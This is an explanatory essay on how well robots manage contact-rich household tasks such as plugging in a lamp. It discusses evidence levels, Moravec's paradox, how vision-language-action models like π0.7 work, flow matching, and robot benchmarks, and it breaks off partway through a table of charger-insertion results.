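# Whether robots can do ordinary manual tasks, such as plugging in a lamp or using a wrench, and what that says about physical AI

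## What the question asks

In 2026 AI models prove famous open conjectures in mathematics, but whether a robot can plug in a lamp depends on what "can" means. People say a robot can do it when an arm pushes one plug into one socket on a laboratory bench. They use the same words for the much harder task of entering a stranger's living room, finding the lamp, untangling its cord and reaching behind the sofa for the socket.

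Roboticists call this kind of work manipulation, which means changing the position or state of objects by touching them. Plugging in a lamp and turning a nut with a wrench are examples of a harder kind, contact-rich manipulation, where success depends on controlling forces while objects press on each other. A plug that is slightly misaligned jams against the wall plate, and a wrench that tilts slips off the nut.

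Forecasters like such tasks because any adult can do them and judging the result takes no expertise. A lamp, for example, either lights up or doesn't. Questions on Metaculus, a website where people post and pool forecasts, include when a machine will match a kindergartner at building with LEGO and when someone will develop a reliable, general household robot. The roboticist Benjie Holson designed a test made up of chores, starting with opening a door that has a round doorknob and working up to buttoning a dress shirt and hanging it up. Scientific American reported his view that dazzling feats are a poor guide to what is difficult for robots, and that robots that do laundry would be more useful than ones that dance or play sport.

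These chores also represent most of the physical work in an economy. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems could keep themselves running if every person died, and their dates differ by decades. Such systems would have to mine quartz, run chip factories and repair power plants. Lee, a journalist who covers robotics, lists work that still needs people, and much of it is ordinary handwork in awkward places, such as climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cable or moving through crawl spaces to connect it. Even if a machine does 99% of the work at a mine in Chile, someone has to be there for the remaining 1%. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* says that cheap and abundant physical labour could relieve hunger and disease, but would also speed up technologies, including weapons, that rival states would compete to build.

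Success at one chore is weak evidence that a robot can do ordinary manual tasks in general. A developer who knows that people will ask about lamps can train a robot on one lamp until it works, and the robot may still be unable to use a wrench or even plug in a different lamp.

### Robots, hands and policies

Most industrial robots are scripted, meaning they repeat a fixed series of motions that engineers have programmed. Epoch AI's *Where autonomy works*, a survey of what robots could do in 2026, gives the example of an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. In *Robots That Rove*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1984) explained that an arm bolted beside an assembly line meets nearly identical conditions each time, so a method that handles the common case very efficiently works better than a general one that can also handle rare surprises. But according to Li, Wang and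 colleagues (2025), in *The Developments and Challenges towards Dexterous and Embodied Robotic Manipulation*, the early pre-programmed robots could not sense their surroundings, so they could not adjust if a part was in a different position or had a different shape. Cameras later let robots correct their movements as they went, though these robots still relied on an accurate model of the part.

A person steers a teleoperated robot remotely, either to get the job done or to record examples for training. An autonomous robot senses its surroundings, decides and acts without anyone steering it. Epoch AI notes that, by this definition, the large majority of industrial robots now in use are not autonomous. A short video of a lamp going on can look much the same for all three kinds of robot.

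An autonomous robot's decisions come from a policy, a program (usually a trained neural network) that turns what the robot senses into its next movements. The policy takes in camera images and joint positions, outputs a small movement, and repeats this many times a second until the plug is fully inserted or the attempt has failed.

The robot's hand partly determines what the policy can do. The most common hand is the parallel gripper, which has two flat fingers that only open and close. It is simple and does many jobs well, but Li and colleagues identify two drawbacks. Two fingers touch an object at few points, so some grips are unstable. A gripper also has few degrees of freedom (independent ways of moving), so it cannot turn an object within its grasp, as a person does when rolling a plug round to line up the prongs. The whole arm has to turn the object instead. Li and colleagues also say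 such grippers cannot use tools, but that seems too strong for a wrench, since a gripper can hold the handle while the arm swings it.

Many-fingered hands remove those limits but add others. A learning algorithm has many more possible motions to search through, and every extra point of contact complicates the physics. The hardware also falls short of the human hand. The Allegro Hand, a common research model, has four fingers, each much larger than a person's. The Shadow Hand has slender fingers, but the bulky drive box behind them restricts where the hand can reach.

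Manual tasks also involve touch. Force sensing measures how hard the robot is pushing or twisting, often at the wrist. Tactile sensing measures contact and force at the fingers, where an object starts to slip. Cameras cannot fully replace either, because the hand and the plug tend to block the view of the slots just as the prongs reach them. Lee makes the same point with a simpler example in the debate with Cotra, saying that picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right amount of force.

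The last term, transfer, matters most for judging claims. It means success with objects, places or tasks that were not in the training data. A factory owner can arrange the building around a robot and keep it that way, but a home changes all the time. In Epoch AI's example, nobody would want to retrain the robot after buying new pans or a different duvet. A general-purpose robot, one meant for many different manual tasks in places not built for it, is therefore of little use without transfer. Epoch AI advises assuming no transfer unless a developer has explicitly shown it, which seems right.

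### Five levels of evidence

Someone who says a robot can plug in a lamp may have any of five levels of evidence in mind. The following sections use these levels.

1. Done once. A company posts a demo video in which a robot plugs in a lamp. The hardware can evidently make the movement, but a viewer has no idea how many attempts came before.
2. Done repeatedly in a fixed set-up. The robot plugs the same lamp into the same socket fifty times, with everything starting in the same place, and somebody counts the failures. That yields a success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes the whole task.
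3. With new objects. The robot gets a lamp it never met in training, with a differently shaped plug and a stiffer cord.
4. In new places. Somebody brings the robot to a home that appears nowhere in its training data, where the socket is behind a bookcase and the light is poor.
5. Unattended, with failures rare enough for a user to accept. The owner asks for the lamp, goes out, and comes home to a lit room, week after week, with nobody on call to rescue the robot.

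Robots reached the low levels decades ago. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) describes the "Beast", a machine that engineers at Johns Hopkins University built in the early 1960s. It roamed corridors and recharged itself at wall outlets, using photocells to find the outlet and an arm to feel for the wall plate, all coordinated by a few dozen transistors. This has almost no bearing on whether a robot can pick up a lamp cord from a carpet and plug it in, because the Beast's makers designed its sensors and arm for its own plug.

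The same article estimates the success rate needed for level 5. Industrial customers who tried mobile robots routinely rejected machines that ran perfectly for a month and then got stuck in a corner or fell down the stairs, but they would accept one failure every six months. A household robot that does twenty jobs a day would do about 3,600 in that time, so the equivalent success rate is roughly 99.97%. Improving from 99% to that rate can take a long time, and nobody knows in advance how long. Lee's example is the self-driving company Waymo, whose software handled 99% of cases correctly a decade ago. It proved very hard to predict when it would reach 99.99%.

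These levels do not form a strict progression. A welding arm may run unattended for years and satisfy its owner without ever meeting a new object or a new room. A claim of level 5 therefore needs to include its setting, because level 5 for one joint on one car frame is much narrower than level 5 in any kitchen. Epoch AI's own five grades, from "early research stage" to "production deployment", track how close a task is to commercial use. The two scales can give different results, because a warehouse robot can be commercially useful without any transfer to new places if the warehouse stays the same.

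### Moravec's paradox

Roboticists noticed long ago that it is easier to make a computer prove theorems than plug in a lamp, and they call this Moravec's paradox. Moravec (1988) wrote in *Mind Children* that it is comparatively easy to get adult-level performance out of a computer on intelligence tests or at checkers, and difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He was drawing on laboratory experience. In the 1960s, programs proved theorems and solved calculus problems, and researchers then connected the same sort of computer to a camera and an arm. Moravec recalled in 1984 that, with luck, the resulting robot could find and grab a bright block on a dark table. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) wrote that Carnegie Mellon University had machines that played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, but that the only robotic devices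 then available for picking up the pieces were complex and unreliable.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Our ancestors' survival depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain became very good at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not especially good at it. They fail to notice their skill at seeing and moving because everyone has it.

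Moravec also supported the paradox with a calculation, which people who quote it usually leave out. He compared the nerve circuits of the retina with computer vision programs that do similar work, scaled the result up to the whole brain, and arrived at about ten trillion operations a second. By this estimate, an average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic and a million times worse at perception and movement. Moravec expected the hardware to catch up in less than fifty years, and it has. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) estimates that the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations a second, which is about the raw power of a single Nvidia H100, a chip that AI companies use by the thousand. If robots still struggle with plugs, a shortage of raw computing power is no longer a good explanation.

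Erdil concludes that the brain must have better algorithms for some tasks, and suggests that these are skills that have been under strong selection pressure for a long time, such as perception and movement. A skill's age is not enough, since basic communication is very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil says such skills can be recognized by how little people differ in them, a sameness we mistake for easiness. Some mathematicians are ten times as productive as others, whereas nearly everyone can pick up a cup. Erdil therefore predicted in December 2024 that AI would automate the abstract parts of mathematics and research before the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons. The theorem proofs of 2026 fit the prediction, though it was not very risky, because language models were already improving quickly at mathematics by late 2024.

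The main criticism of the paradox comes from *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter he writes with Sayash Kapoor. Narayanan objects that nobody has ever tested the paradox by taking a sample of all tasks and plotting how hard each is for people against how hard it is for AI. Many tasks are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe or measuring the brightness of an image, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts. Researchers leave out both groups because they find them uninteresting, so the remaining tasks are bound to show that what is hard for one is easy for the other. The Berkman Klein Center's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), a January notice of the essay, summarizes the criticism by saying that the paradox reflects the values of AI technologists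 more than it states a fact.

This point about sampling is correct, but it is a weaker objection to the narrower comparison between proving theorems and plugging in a lamp, which doesn't generalise to all tasks.

Narayanan's second argument applies directly to robots. People used to cite computer vision as a prime example of the paradox, but they stopped after deep learning transformed object recognition around 2012 and 2013. Robotics could change in the same way, so the paradox shouldn't reassure anyone about jobs or safety. This is a strong argument against using the paradox as a forecast. It also supports Moravec's original reasoning, because Narayanan attributes the delay in computer vision to the need for graphics chips, and Moravec had blamed a lack of computing power.

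The essay is less convincing about reasoning. It treats open-ended scientific research as still far from solved, which the proofs of 2026 have made out of date, at least for mathematics. But Narayanan also suggests that AI improves fastest where it can get immediate, accurate feedback on millions of attempts, as in chess. Mathematical proofs come much closer to that than legal arguments do, which would explain those results without appealing to evolution. Plugging in a lamp also gives clear feedback, but a real robot needs real time for every attempt.

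Several readers defended Moravec in the comments on AI as Normal Technology. One said that the physical world contains more information, since a chess position fits in 32 bytes while exabytes would not fully describe a flower. That is true, but a robot doesn't need a full description of a flower to pick it, and the open question is what information it does need. Another objected that Narayanan uses "hard" for tasks that take long practice, tasks that are laborious and tasks that are merely unpleasant. Football, which the essay counts as easy for people, is difficult for most of them. A third said that one square millimetre of skin holds separate sensors for a slap, a caress and a burn. The same commenter noted how much a person must know about an object to hold it properly, since a small round yellow one might be a tennis ball, a muffin or a day-old chick.

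The most persuasive reply came from a commenter who wrote that Moravec's paradox records an irony, that chess and calculation turned out to be trivial for a simple computer while filling a dishwasher did not, and was never meant to cover every task. This reading survives Narayanan's objection, but forecasters can't use it to predict when robots will manage such tasks. Some forecasters expect progress on cognitive work to help close the gap. *The AI industrial explosion, part 5* argues that an AI able to do any remote job could probably operate robots as well.

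## How robots are taught to handle objects

Most general-purpose robots in 2026 run on a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Engineers make a VLA by further training a model of images and text to output robot movements. A general language model can also steer a robot without that extra training, but most of the industry follows the VLA design that Google introduced in July 2023 with RT-2. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, compares RT-2 to GPT-3, the 2020 language model that could translate, answer trivia questions and do many other tasks without separate training for each.

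### From a camera image to a movement

Before RT-2, Google used two models in sequence. A large one produced instructions in English, such as "move the blue block to the left", and a small one on the robot turned them into motor commands. The RT-2 team removed the small model and trained the large one to output the movements directly, as strings of numbers. At each step, RT-2 received a camera image and a prompt for the robot's next action in a task, such as moving a Coke can to a photo of Taylor Swift on the counter. Three numbers in its output set the gripper's position, three set its angle and one set how far it should open. The arm moved a few inches, and the process repeated with a new image, dozens of times per task.

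A robot controlled by the RT-2 model moved a can to a photo of Taylor Swift, although she appeared nowhere in its robot data. RT-2 had learned her face from the web and the arm movement from robot recordings. The ability to combine the two is the main reason for building a robot's control policy on a model of images and text.

RT-2 was much less suited to delicate work. Each reply gave a single movement, and the model was so large that it ran in a data centre and sent its commands over the network. Karol Hausman, a member of the RT-2 team, left Google with other roboticists to found Physical Intelligence. The company's first model, π0, outputs a whole second of movement at a time (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024).

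The latest model, π0.7, works in the same way, as Ai, Amin and colleagues describe in *π0.7*. When told to plug in a lamp, the model takes in that instruction, the angles of the robot's joints and images from up to four cameras, including one on each wrist. It also gets up to six past frames from each camera, a second apart, which give it some record of what has just happened. An encoder converts the images into the same kind of internal code as the words, and a language model with four billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) processes everything together.

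A second, smaller network called the action expert uses the result to produce an action chunk, a short sequence of movements. In π0.7 a chunk is the next 50 target positions for the joints and grippers. Most of the company's robots carry out 50 positions a second, so a chunk covers one second. The robot executes only the first 15 or 25 positions while the model computes a new chunk from newer images.

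The model computes positions in chunks because it is too slow to compute each one separately. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 to cope with delays of up to 0.24 seconds between an image and the movement based on it. Such a delay is unlikely to matter when the robot folds a shirt. But if the prongs of a plug catch on the edge of a slot, the arm may keep pushing towards an outdated target for much of a second, and the model receives no force measurements.

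### Flow matching

The action expert has to output precise numbers, and often more than one answer is right. If a plug has two equal prongs and fits its socket either way up, the people recording demonstrations will sometimes roll the wrist a quarter turn left and sometimes a quarter turn right. A network that learns to minimise its average error will output an angle halfway between the two, with the prongs crosswise to the slots. The π models avoid this with a method called flow matching, in which the network learns to turn random noise into one of the recorded actions.

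For each training step, the program takes a recorded action A, draws a random number e from a bell curve centred on zero, and picks a number t between 0 and 1. It then mixes the action with the noise:

x = tA + (1 − t)e

At t = 0 the mixture x is pure noise, e, and at t = 1 it is the recorded action, A. In between, x moves in a straight line at a constant speed of A − e. The network receives x, t, the images, the instruction and the joint angles, and outputs a speed v. Training adjusts the network to minimize the squared error, (v − (A − e))².

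Black and colleagues print the target with the opposite sign, as e − A, but their procedure for generating actions works only with A − e. Later papers such as *AcrossWAM1.0* (2026) use A − e.

When the robot is working there is no recorded action to aim at. The program starts at t = 0 with fresh noise as x, asks the network for v, and moves x a small step in that direction:

new x = x + (step size) × v

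It repeats this until t reaches 1, and the final x is the action. These steps integrate v from t = 0 to t = 1. π0 takes ten steps and π0.7 takes five.

In an example with one joint, the wrist, a value of 1 means a quarter turn to the right. A recorded demonstration has A = 0.8, or 72 degrees. The program draws e = −0.4 and t = 0.25, so x = 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1. The target is 0.8 − (−0.4) = 1.2. If the network outputs 1.0, the squared error is 0.04, and training raises the output slightly.

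Suppose every demonstration of this scene had A = 0.8 and the network has been trained perfectly. Starting from noise of −0.4, it outputs 1.2 at every step, and four steps of 0.25 take x to −0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Starting from 1.6, it outputs −0.8 at every step, and x goes to 1.4, 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8. In both cases the wrist ends at 72 degrees.

With the two-way plug, half the demonstrations have A = 1 and half have A = −1. At t = 0, x is unrelated to the direction of the turn, so the best output points towards the middle. As t grows, a positive x becomes much more likely to belong to a right turn, and the output shifts that way. Starting from 0.5, a perfect network takes x to 0.38, 0.31, 0.42 and 1.00. Starting from −0.5, it takes x through the same values with the signs reversed, ending at −1.00. The wrist therefore makes a full quarter turn in one direction or the other and does not stop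 in between.

A real chunk contains far more numbers. In π0 it has 50 positions with up to 18 numbers each, and the network moves all of them from noise to action together. The action expert has to run again at every step, which adds to the delay. *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models*, an October 2026 paper, names this delay and the cost of training as weaknesses of such policies, and proposes starting from the movements the robot has just made instead of from noise.

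Physical Intelligence also tries to keep the model from losing what it knows about images and text as it learns to move. In the version that *π∗0.6* (2025) describes, the training signal from the action expert doesn't reach the rest of the model.

### Where the recordings come from

Flow matching reproduces whatever mixture of actions is in the recordings, clumsy ones included, so a great deal depends on how people make them.

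Teleoperation gives the closest match to what the policy will have to do, because the recording pairs the robot's own camera images with its own joint movements. It is also slow and expensive, because every operator needs a robot. For RT-2, Google recorded more than 130,000 demonstrations with 13 robots over 17 months. Black and colleagues had about 10,000 hours of recordings for π0. The movements are also slower and less fluid than a person's own, because the operator usually can't feel what the gripper touches, sees the scene poorly and works with a delay. Generalist's *GEN-1* cites these problems in explaining why the company collects its data differently.

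Generalist, a start-up whose founders came from Google DeepMind and Boston Dynamics, starts by collecting data without a robot. Li (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, a Chinese magazine article about the company, describes people using handheld grippers fitted with cameras to do ordinary work in homes, warehouses and factories. They move at natural speed and feel the contact themselves, but the device records those forces only if it has force sensors. The recordings also contain no robot arm, so they can't show how its joints should bring the gripper to a socket behind a sofa, or whether the arm can reach it. Generalist later supplies this information with about an hour of robot data for each task.

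Video of people is the most plentiful source of training data and shows the widest range of objects and rooms. It lacks forces and joint movements, and a single camera gives only a rough idea of where the fingers are. In *What Matters When Cotraining Robot Manipulation Policies on Everyday Human Videos?*, Li, Prakash and colleagues (2026) trained policies for six tasks, including stacking and pouring, and tested them on new objects against new backgrounds. With 150 robot demonstrations per task, the policies succeeded 12.0% of the time. Adding 28 hours of cooking video, with hand positions worked out from several cameras, raised this to 41.7%. When the researchers instead estimated hand positions with a method that needs only one camera, as they would have to for most internet video, the rate was 24.7%. With 500 robot demonstrations per task, the video helped less, raising success from 53.6%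 to 66.1%.

Simulation can record everything, including the force on each finger, without wearing down a robot. But simulators only approximate friction and the slight give of a plastic plug, so a policy can learn movements that work in the simulator and fail on a real socket. This is a serious drawback for contact-rich tasks. Generalist uses no simulated data in the main training of its models.

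In reinforcement learning, the robot tries the task itself and receives a score, and training favours the actions that led to good scores. It is the only one of these methods that can discover better movements than people demonstrated. Its training data also includes the policy's own typical mistakes, which demonstrations rarely contain. But somebody has to define the score and put the lamp back after each attempt, and every attempt takes time. Physical Intelligence trained separate versions of π∗0.6 this way to make espresso, build boxes and fold laundry. In March 2026 the company published a more efficient method for precise manipulation.

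Many developers mix these sources, which brings back the problem of clumsy recordings. π0.7 learned from teleoperation, video of people, web data and recordings of earlier models at work, including their failures. Ai and colleagues labelled the robot recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot is working, they ask for quality 5, high speed and no mistakes. In tests on laundry, adding lower-quality recordings could make the model worse without the labels, but with them it kept improving as the data grew. The labels also let π0.7 learn what the π∗0.6 specialists had learned, so that one model roughly matched all of them.

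### π0.7 and the developer interface

A robot's success rate on a task is hard to interpret without knowing how much it was trained on that task. Physical Intelligence fine-tuned its π0 model on about 5 hours of demonstrations for the simplest tasks and 100 hours or more for the most complex. It released π0.7 in April 2026 to avoid the need for this fine-tuning, and the main π0.7 results come from a single model with no task-specific fine-tuning.

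π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks that were in its training data. It succeeds 60–80% of the time on tasks it wasn't trained on, or on familiar tasks with a robot that had never done them. The most careful test was folding T-shirts with a pair of heavy industrial arms, for which the company had no laundry recordings. π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time, and ten expert teleoperators, who had also never folded shirts with those arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time. This is good evidence that skills can transfer from one robot to another, but it doesn't show that the robot folds shirts as well as a person does by hand, because the operators were using unfamiliar machinery.

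Longer new tasks still needed help. When the team told π0.7 to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it completed part of the job after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. After the team trained a separate high-level model on those spoken steps, the robot could do the task without coaching. This version was not zero-shot, although the extra training used instructions, not movements.

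Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), which announced the model, reports that a long search of the training data found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, along with some related clips in a public dataset. Ai and colleagues concede that with so much data they can't say definitively which tasks are unseen. The same doubt applies to any claim that a robot plugged in a lamp without training. Even if the developer never deliberately recorded a lamp, the data may include many recordings of phone chargers being plugged in.

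Fine-tuning is still the usual way to prepare a robot for commercial jobs. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes an interface for outside developers, which the company opened as a test version in October 2026. Developers upload demonstrations, fine-tune a π model on the company's computers and run it over the internet. They then look at the failures, record more demonstrations and train again. Almond, a robot maker in San Francisco, spent four days on this before its two-armed robot could smooth the edges of spacers that go into the robot itself. Some users had trouble with their network connections, which is a serious problem because the policy must send a new chunk of actions two or three times a second.

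### Predicting the scene as well as the movement

π0.7 can also work from a picture of its goal. A separate model draws what the cameras should show at the end of the current step, for example a hand holding the open fridge door, and the action expert works out how to get there. World action models build prediction into the policy more fully. An ordinary VLA goes straight from images and words to movements, while a world action model also predicts how the scene will change and uses that prediction in choosing the movement. In *AcrossWAM1.0*, for instance, the flow-matching action expert receives the current image features together with predicted features from a moment later. One attraction is that any video can teach prediction, even without recorded joint movements. The risk is that a wrong prediction leads to a wrong movement, and the gap between a prong that enters its slot and one that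 jams may be too small to show up in a predicted image.

### Gemini Robotics

Google DeepMind's models work on a wider range of robots. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini Robotics 1.5 could transfer motions learned on one robot to another without being specialised for each. According to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, Gemini Robotics 2, which followed in July 2026, could tie knots and seal a ziplock bag with the 22-joint, five-fingered hand of a humanoid called Apollo. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* reports that the model can also screw in a light bulb, and that engineers can adapt it to any two-armed robot in a few hours.

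In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) announced the current version on 10 November as the company's most capable VLA, with improvements in dexterity, reliability and safety. According to Google DeepMind's product page, also titled *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, the model controls everything from tabletop arms to whole humanoids, which can step, squat and bend without losing their balance, and it reaches "human-level dexterity" with 22-degree-of-freedom hands. The page doesn't give success rates, numbers of trials or the amount of fine-tuning done beforehand, so on its own it is level 1 evidence at best.

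### GEN-1 and the case for more data

Generalist has made the strongest public case that robots improve predictably with more data, as language models did. The company trains about 99% of its models' parameters from scratch instead of starting from a model of images and text, so they are not VLAs in the strict sense. For GEN-0, released in November 2025, it trained models of several sizes on 270,000 hours of recordings. Models with one billion parameters soon stopped improving, while those with seven billion or more kept improving with more data and applied more of what they learned to new tasks.

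GEN-1 followed in April 2026, with more than 500,000 hours. Generalist reports that average success on a set of simple tasks rose from 64% with GEN-0 to 99% with GEN-1, in each case after fine-tuning on roughly an hour of robot data per task. A version with no general training beforehand managed 19%. These averages equal the means of the three tasks for which the company publishes separate figures, so they appear to rest on just three tasks:

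| Task | No general training | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

The rise from 19% to 64% is convincing evidence for general training, because the two versions have the same design and only one had that training. The rise from 64% to 99% is harder to interpret. Generalist nearly doubled its data, but it also used more computing power and added reinforcement learning, new fine-tuning techniques and a new way of running the model, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gain came from the data.

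GEN-1's long runs are solid level 2 evidence. It folded 86 T-shirts and packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row without intervention. It also folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for earlier models. Generalist acknowledges that some tasks it tried do not reach a 99% success rate, and that some jobs need a higher rate than that. At 99%, a robot doing twenty jobs a day in a home would fail about once every five days.

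### Physical prompting

GEN-1.5, from August 2026, can pick up a task from a single example, without any change to its parameters. A person takes 3 to 12 seconds to do the task once with a pair of hand-held grippers. The experimenter places that recording in the model's 30-second memory, and the rest of the memory fills with live images from the robot. The model then attempts the task with the objects in new positions. Generalist calls this physical prompting, because it resembles putting a worked example into a chatbot's prompt.

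Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports an average success rate of 59% over ten short tasks, such as opening zippers, unscrewing jars and taking money out of a wallet. Fine-tuning on five minutes of demonstrations for each task, with only ten small updates to the parameters, raised the rate to 83%. When the experimenters put two examples in memory, one of unzipping a pouch and one of taking money out of it, the robot did both in sequence and supplied the movements in between. For some tasks, an example recorded in a simulator also worked, although the model had never trained on simulated data.

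The 59% is remarkable for so little instruction, but far too low for household use. It is also unclear how much the model learned from the example. Li quotes Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at Nvidia and is cautiously optimistic, as saying that the result depends on how far the new tasks are from the model's earlier training. The training data, half a million hours of people at work, must include many jars and zippers. Generalist says it didn't deliberately add the test tasks to the data, but it also compares this quick adaptation to reminding the model of something it nearly knows. All the figures come from the company, which has not published enough detail for anyone else to reproduce them.

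For the lamp, a physical prompt could show the robot within seconds which plug goes into which socket, but the robot would still need to have learned from earlier data how to seat a plug that doesn't go in on the first push.

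## Plugging in a lamp, step by step

Most published tests of robots that plug things in begin with the plug already in the robot's grip and the socket in view of its camera. Plugging in a lamp in a living room takes more steps. The robot has to find the socket, pick up the cord, turn the plug to the right angle, line up the prongs with the slots, push until the plug is fully in, let go, and switch the lamp on.

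### The seven steps

Epoch AI points out that a robot crossing a room can be 10 cm off and still arrive. To insert a plug, it has to be accurate to within millimetres. In the tests for *OV-PEAR* (2026), a robot pushing a USB plug into its socket succeeded every time if it started within 3 mm and 1° of the right position. A camera can guide a robot that precisely when the socket is in plain sight, but not when a bookcase blocks the view. *InsertionNet* (2021), a system that learned 16 insertion and threading tasks, had trouble when the plug and socket were similar in colour, and white plugs on white wall plates are common in homes.

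A cord is awkward to pick up because it twists and sags, which is why Epoch AI rates cables as much harder for robots than rigid connectors such as a USB stick. The robot has to tell the plug from the rest of the cord, perhaps on a patterned carpet, and grip the plug itself, because a plug dangling from a pinched cord swings about. The cord exerts very little force until it pulls tight, and a robot that doesn't notice when this happens can drag the lamp off the table.

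The robot then has to turn the plug so the prongs line up with the socket. A two-fingered gripper can't roll the plug as a person does, so the robot has to turn its whole arm, if the furniture leaves room, or pass the plug to a second arm. It also has to track the plug's position in its gripper, because the plug can shift. With USB, Ethernet and heavy industrial connectors, the robot in *OV-PEAR* usually found and grasped the part, but insertions failed when the part shifted after the grasp.

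Lining up the prongs needs the most precision. *ContactDP* (Xing, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used factory connectors whose specifications allow deviations of 0.13 mm in size and 2° in angle, with a gap of only a few hundredths of a millimetre between plug and socket. A household plug allows more error. *Contact Harness* (Shan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorted 15 kinds of connector by difficulty and put the power plug in the easiest group, connectors that look large to the camera, are simple to align and are short or fit loosely. Angle still matters, because a 2° tilt moves the tip of a 15 mm prong sideways by about half a millimetre. When people cannot see the slots, they rest the prongs on the plate and slide them about until they drop in. A robot can do the same only if it senses the sideways resistance and responds to it.

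The force needed to push in a plug varies widely. In *ContactBench 1.0*, a set of standard tests for tasks that depend on touch and force, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a robot insert a charger into two shop-bought outlets, ten times each. Peak forces ranged from 5.24 to 37.18 newtons, roughly what it takes to hold up half a kilogram at the low end and nearly four kilograms at the high end. A robot can't tell how tight a socket is by looking at it, so it can't choose the force in advance.

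Many robots handle this with impedance control, in which the arm behaves like a spring attached to a target point:

force = stiffness × (target position − actual position)

If the arm's stiffness is 500 newtons per metre and something blocks the plug, a target 2 cm further in produces a push of 10 newtons. To match the range of forces that Xiang and colleagues measured, the target would have to run from about 1 cm to 7.4 cm ahead of the plug. Xing and colleagues made their arm stiff sideways to keep it aligned, and soft in the direction of the push so that it gives way when the plug catches. If the friction coefficient between pad and plug is 0.5, each of two fingers must also squeeze with 37 newtons to deliver a 37-newton push without slipping.

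The robot also has to recognise when the plug is fully in. High force with no movement can mean that the plug is fully in or that its prongs have jammed against the plate, and only the depth shows which. Depth is hard to judge from a wrist camera, and some of the policies that Xiang and colleagues tested stopped with a well-aligned charger only partly inserted. For this reason, Shan and colleagues counted a success only when the connector reached its mechanical stop, regardless of how it looked.

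If a finger sticks or the arm drifts as the gripper opens, the robot can pull the plug back out. Good tests therefore count a trial as a success only after the robot has released the plug.

The last step is the switch, which may be a knob on the base, a rocker halfway down the cord or a chain. A doorknob experiment by Xiang and colleagues suggests how much that variety matters. They trained four policies to open a door with a knob 60 mm across, and each succeeded 29 or 30 times out of 30. When they fitted a knob 5 mm narrower, all four policies failed all ten attempts. The policies closed the gripper only to the width that fitted the old knob, so it never took hold of the new one. With a lamp, the result is easy to see, but if the lamp stays dark, the robot has to work out whether the cause is the switch, the bulb, a half-inserted plug or a dead outlet.

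### ContactBench 1.0 and the charger

ContactBench 1.0, from October 2026, is the most careful public test of the lining-up and pushing steps with an ordinary plug. Xiang and colleagues, who work at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Stanford, watched people do everyday jobs and picked out eight skills that most such jobs combine:

- grasping thin or small objects
- grasping several objects at once
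- grasping one object out of clutter
- placing an object where the surroundings leave little room
- repositioning an object within the hand
- controlling the contact between a held object and something else, as with a screwdriver
- moving things with joints, such as doors and dials
- inserting and aligning

They turned these into 36 tasks. Thirty-one are short and need one or two skills. The other five are long, such as taking a set of keys from a hook, choosing the right one, unlocking a door and opening it.

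Laboratories have found it hard to compare results on such tasks because each uses its own objects. Xiang and colleagues designed more than 40 objects that anyone can make from ordinary plastic on a consumer 3D printer. Printed parts usually fit loosely and offer little resistance, and a tighter fit would vary between laboratories because printers differ in accuracy. The designers therefore put a printed spring inside each mechanism. The spring's force depends on its shape and material and hardly at all on the fit. Their printed outlets need between 8.04 and 29.26 newtons of force, within the range of real outlets, and outlets from two different printers differed by at most 1.19 newtons. Because the spring is hidden, a researcher can also make an outlet tighter without changing how it looks.

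For the charger task, the researchers used one arm with a two-fingered gripper and a camera on the wrist. A person recorded 100 demonstrations with a hand-held gripper, watching only the video from its camera so as to have no better view than the robot would. The researchers trained four policies on those recordings and gave each one 30 trials of up to a minute, using the same 30 starting positions for all four. The charger, a block with no cord, started in the gripper. Velcro held the outlet to a board, at a point that varied within a 15 cm square. A trial counted as a success if the charger went in far enough that a further push did not noticeably move it, and the robot then let go, moved away and stopped.

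| Policy | Has touch sensing | Successes in 30 trials | Trials with force above 40 newtons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | No | 2 | 80% |
| Reactive Diffusion Policy | Yes | 4 | 83% |
| π0.5 | No | 6 | 40% |
| FTP-1 | Yes | 4 | 40% |

Diffusion Policy, which turns noise into movements much as flow matching does, learned the task from the 100 demonstrations alone. Reactive Diffusion Policy adds a fast layer that adjusts the movement in response to touch. π0.5 is an earlier model in the same family as Physical Intelligence's π0.7, and FTP-1 is π0.5 trained further on touch data from many robots.

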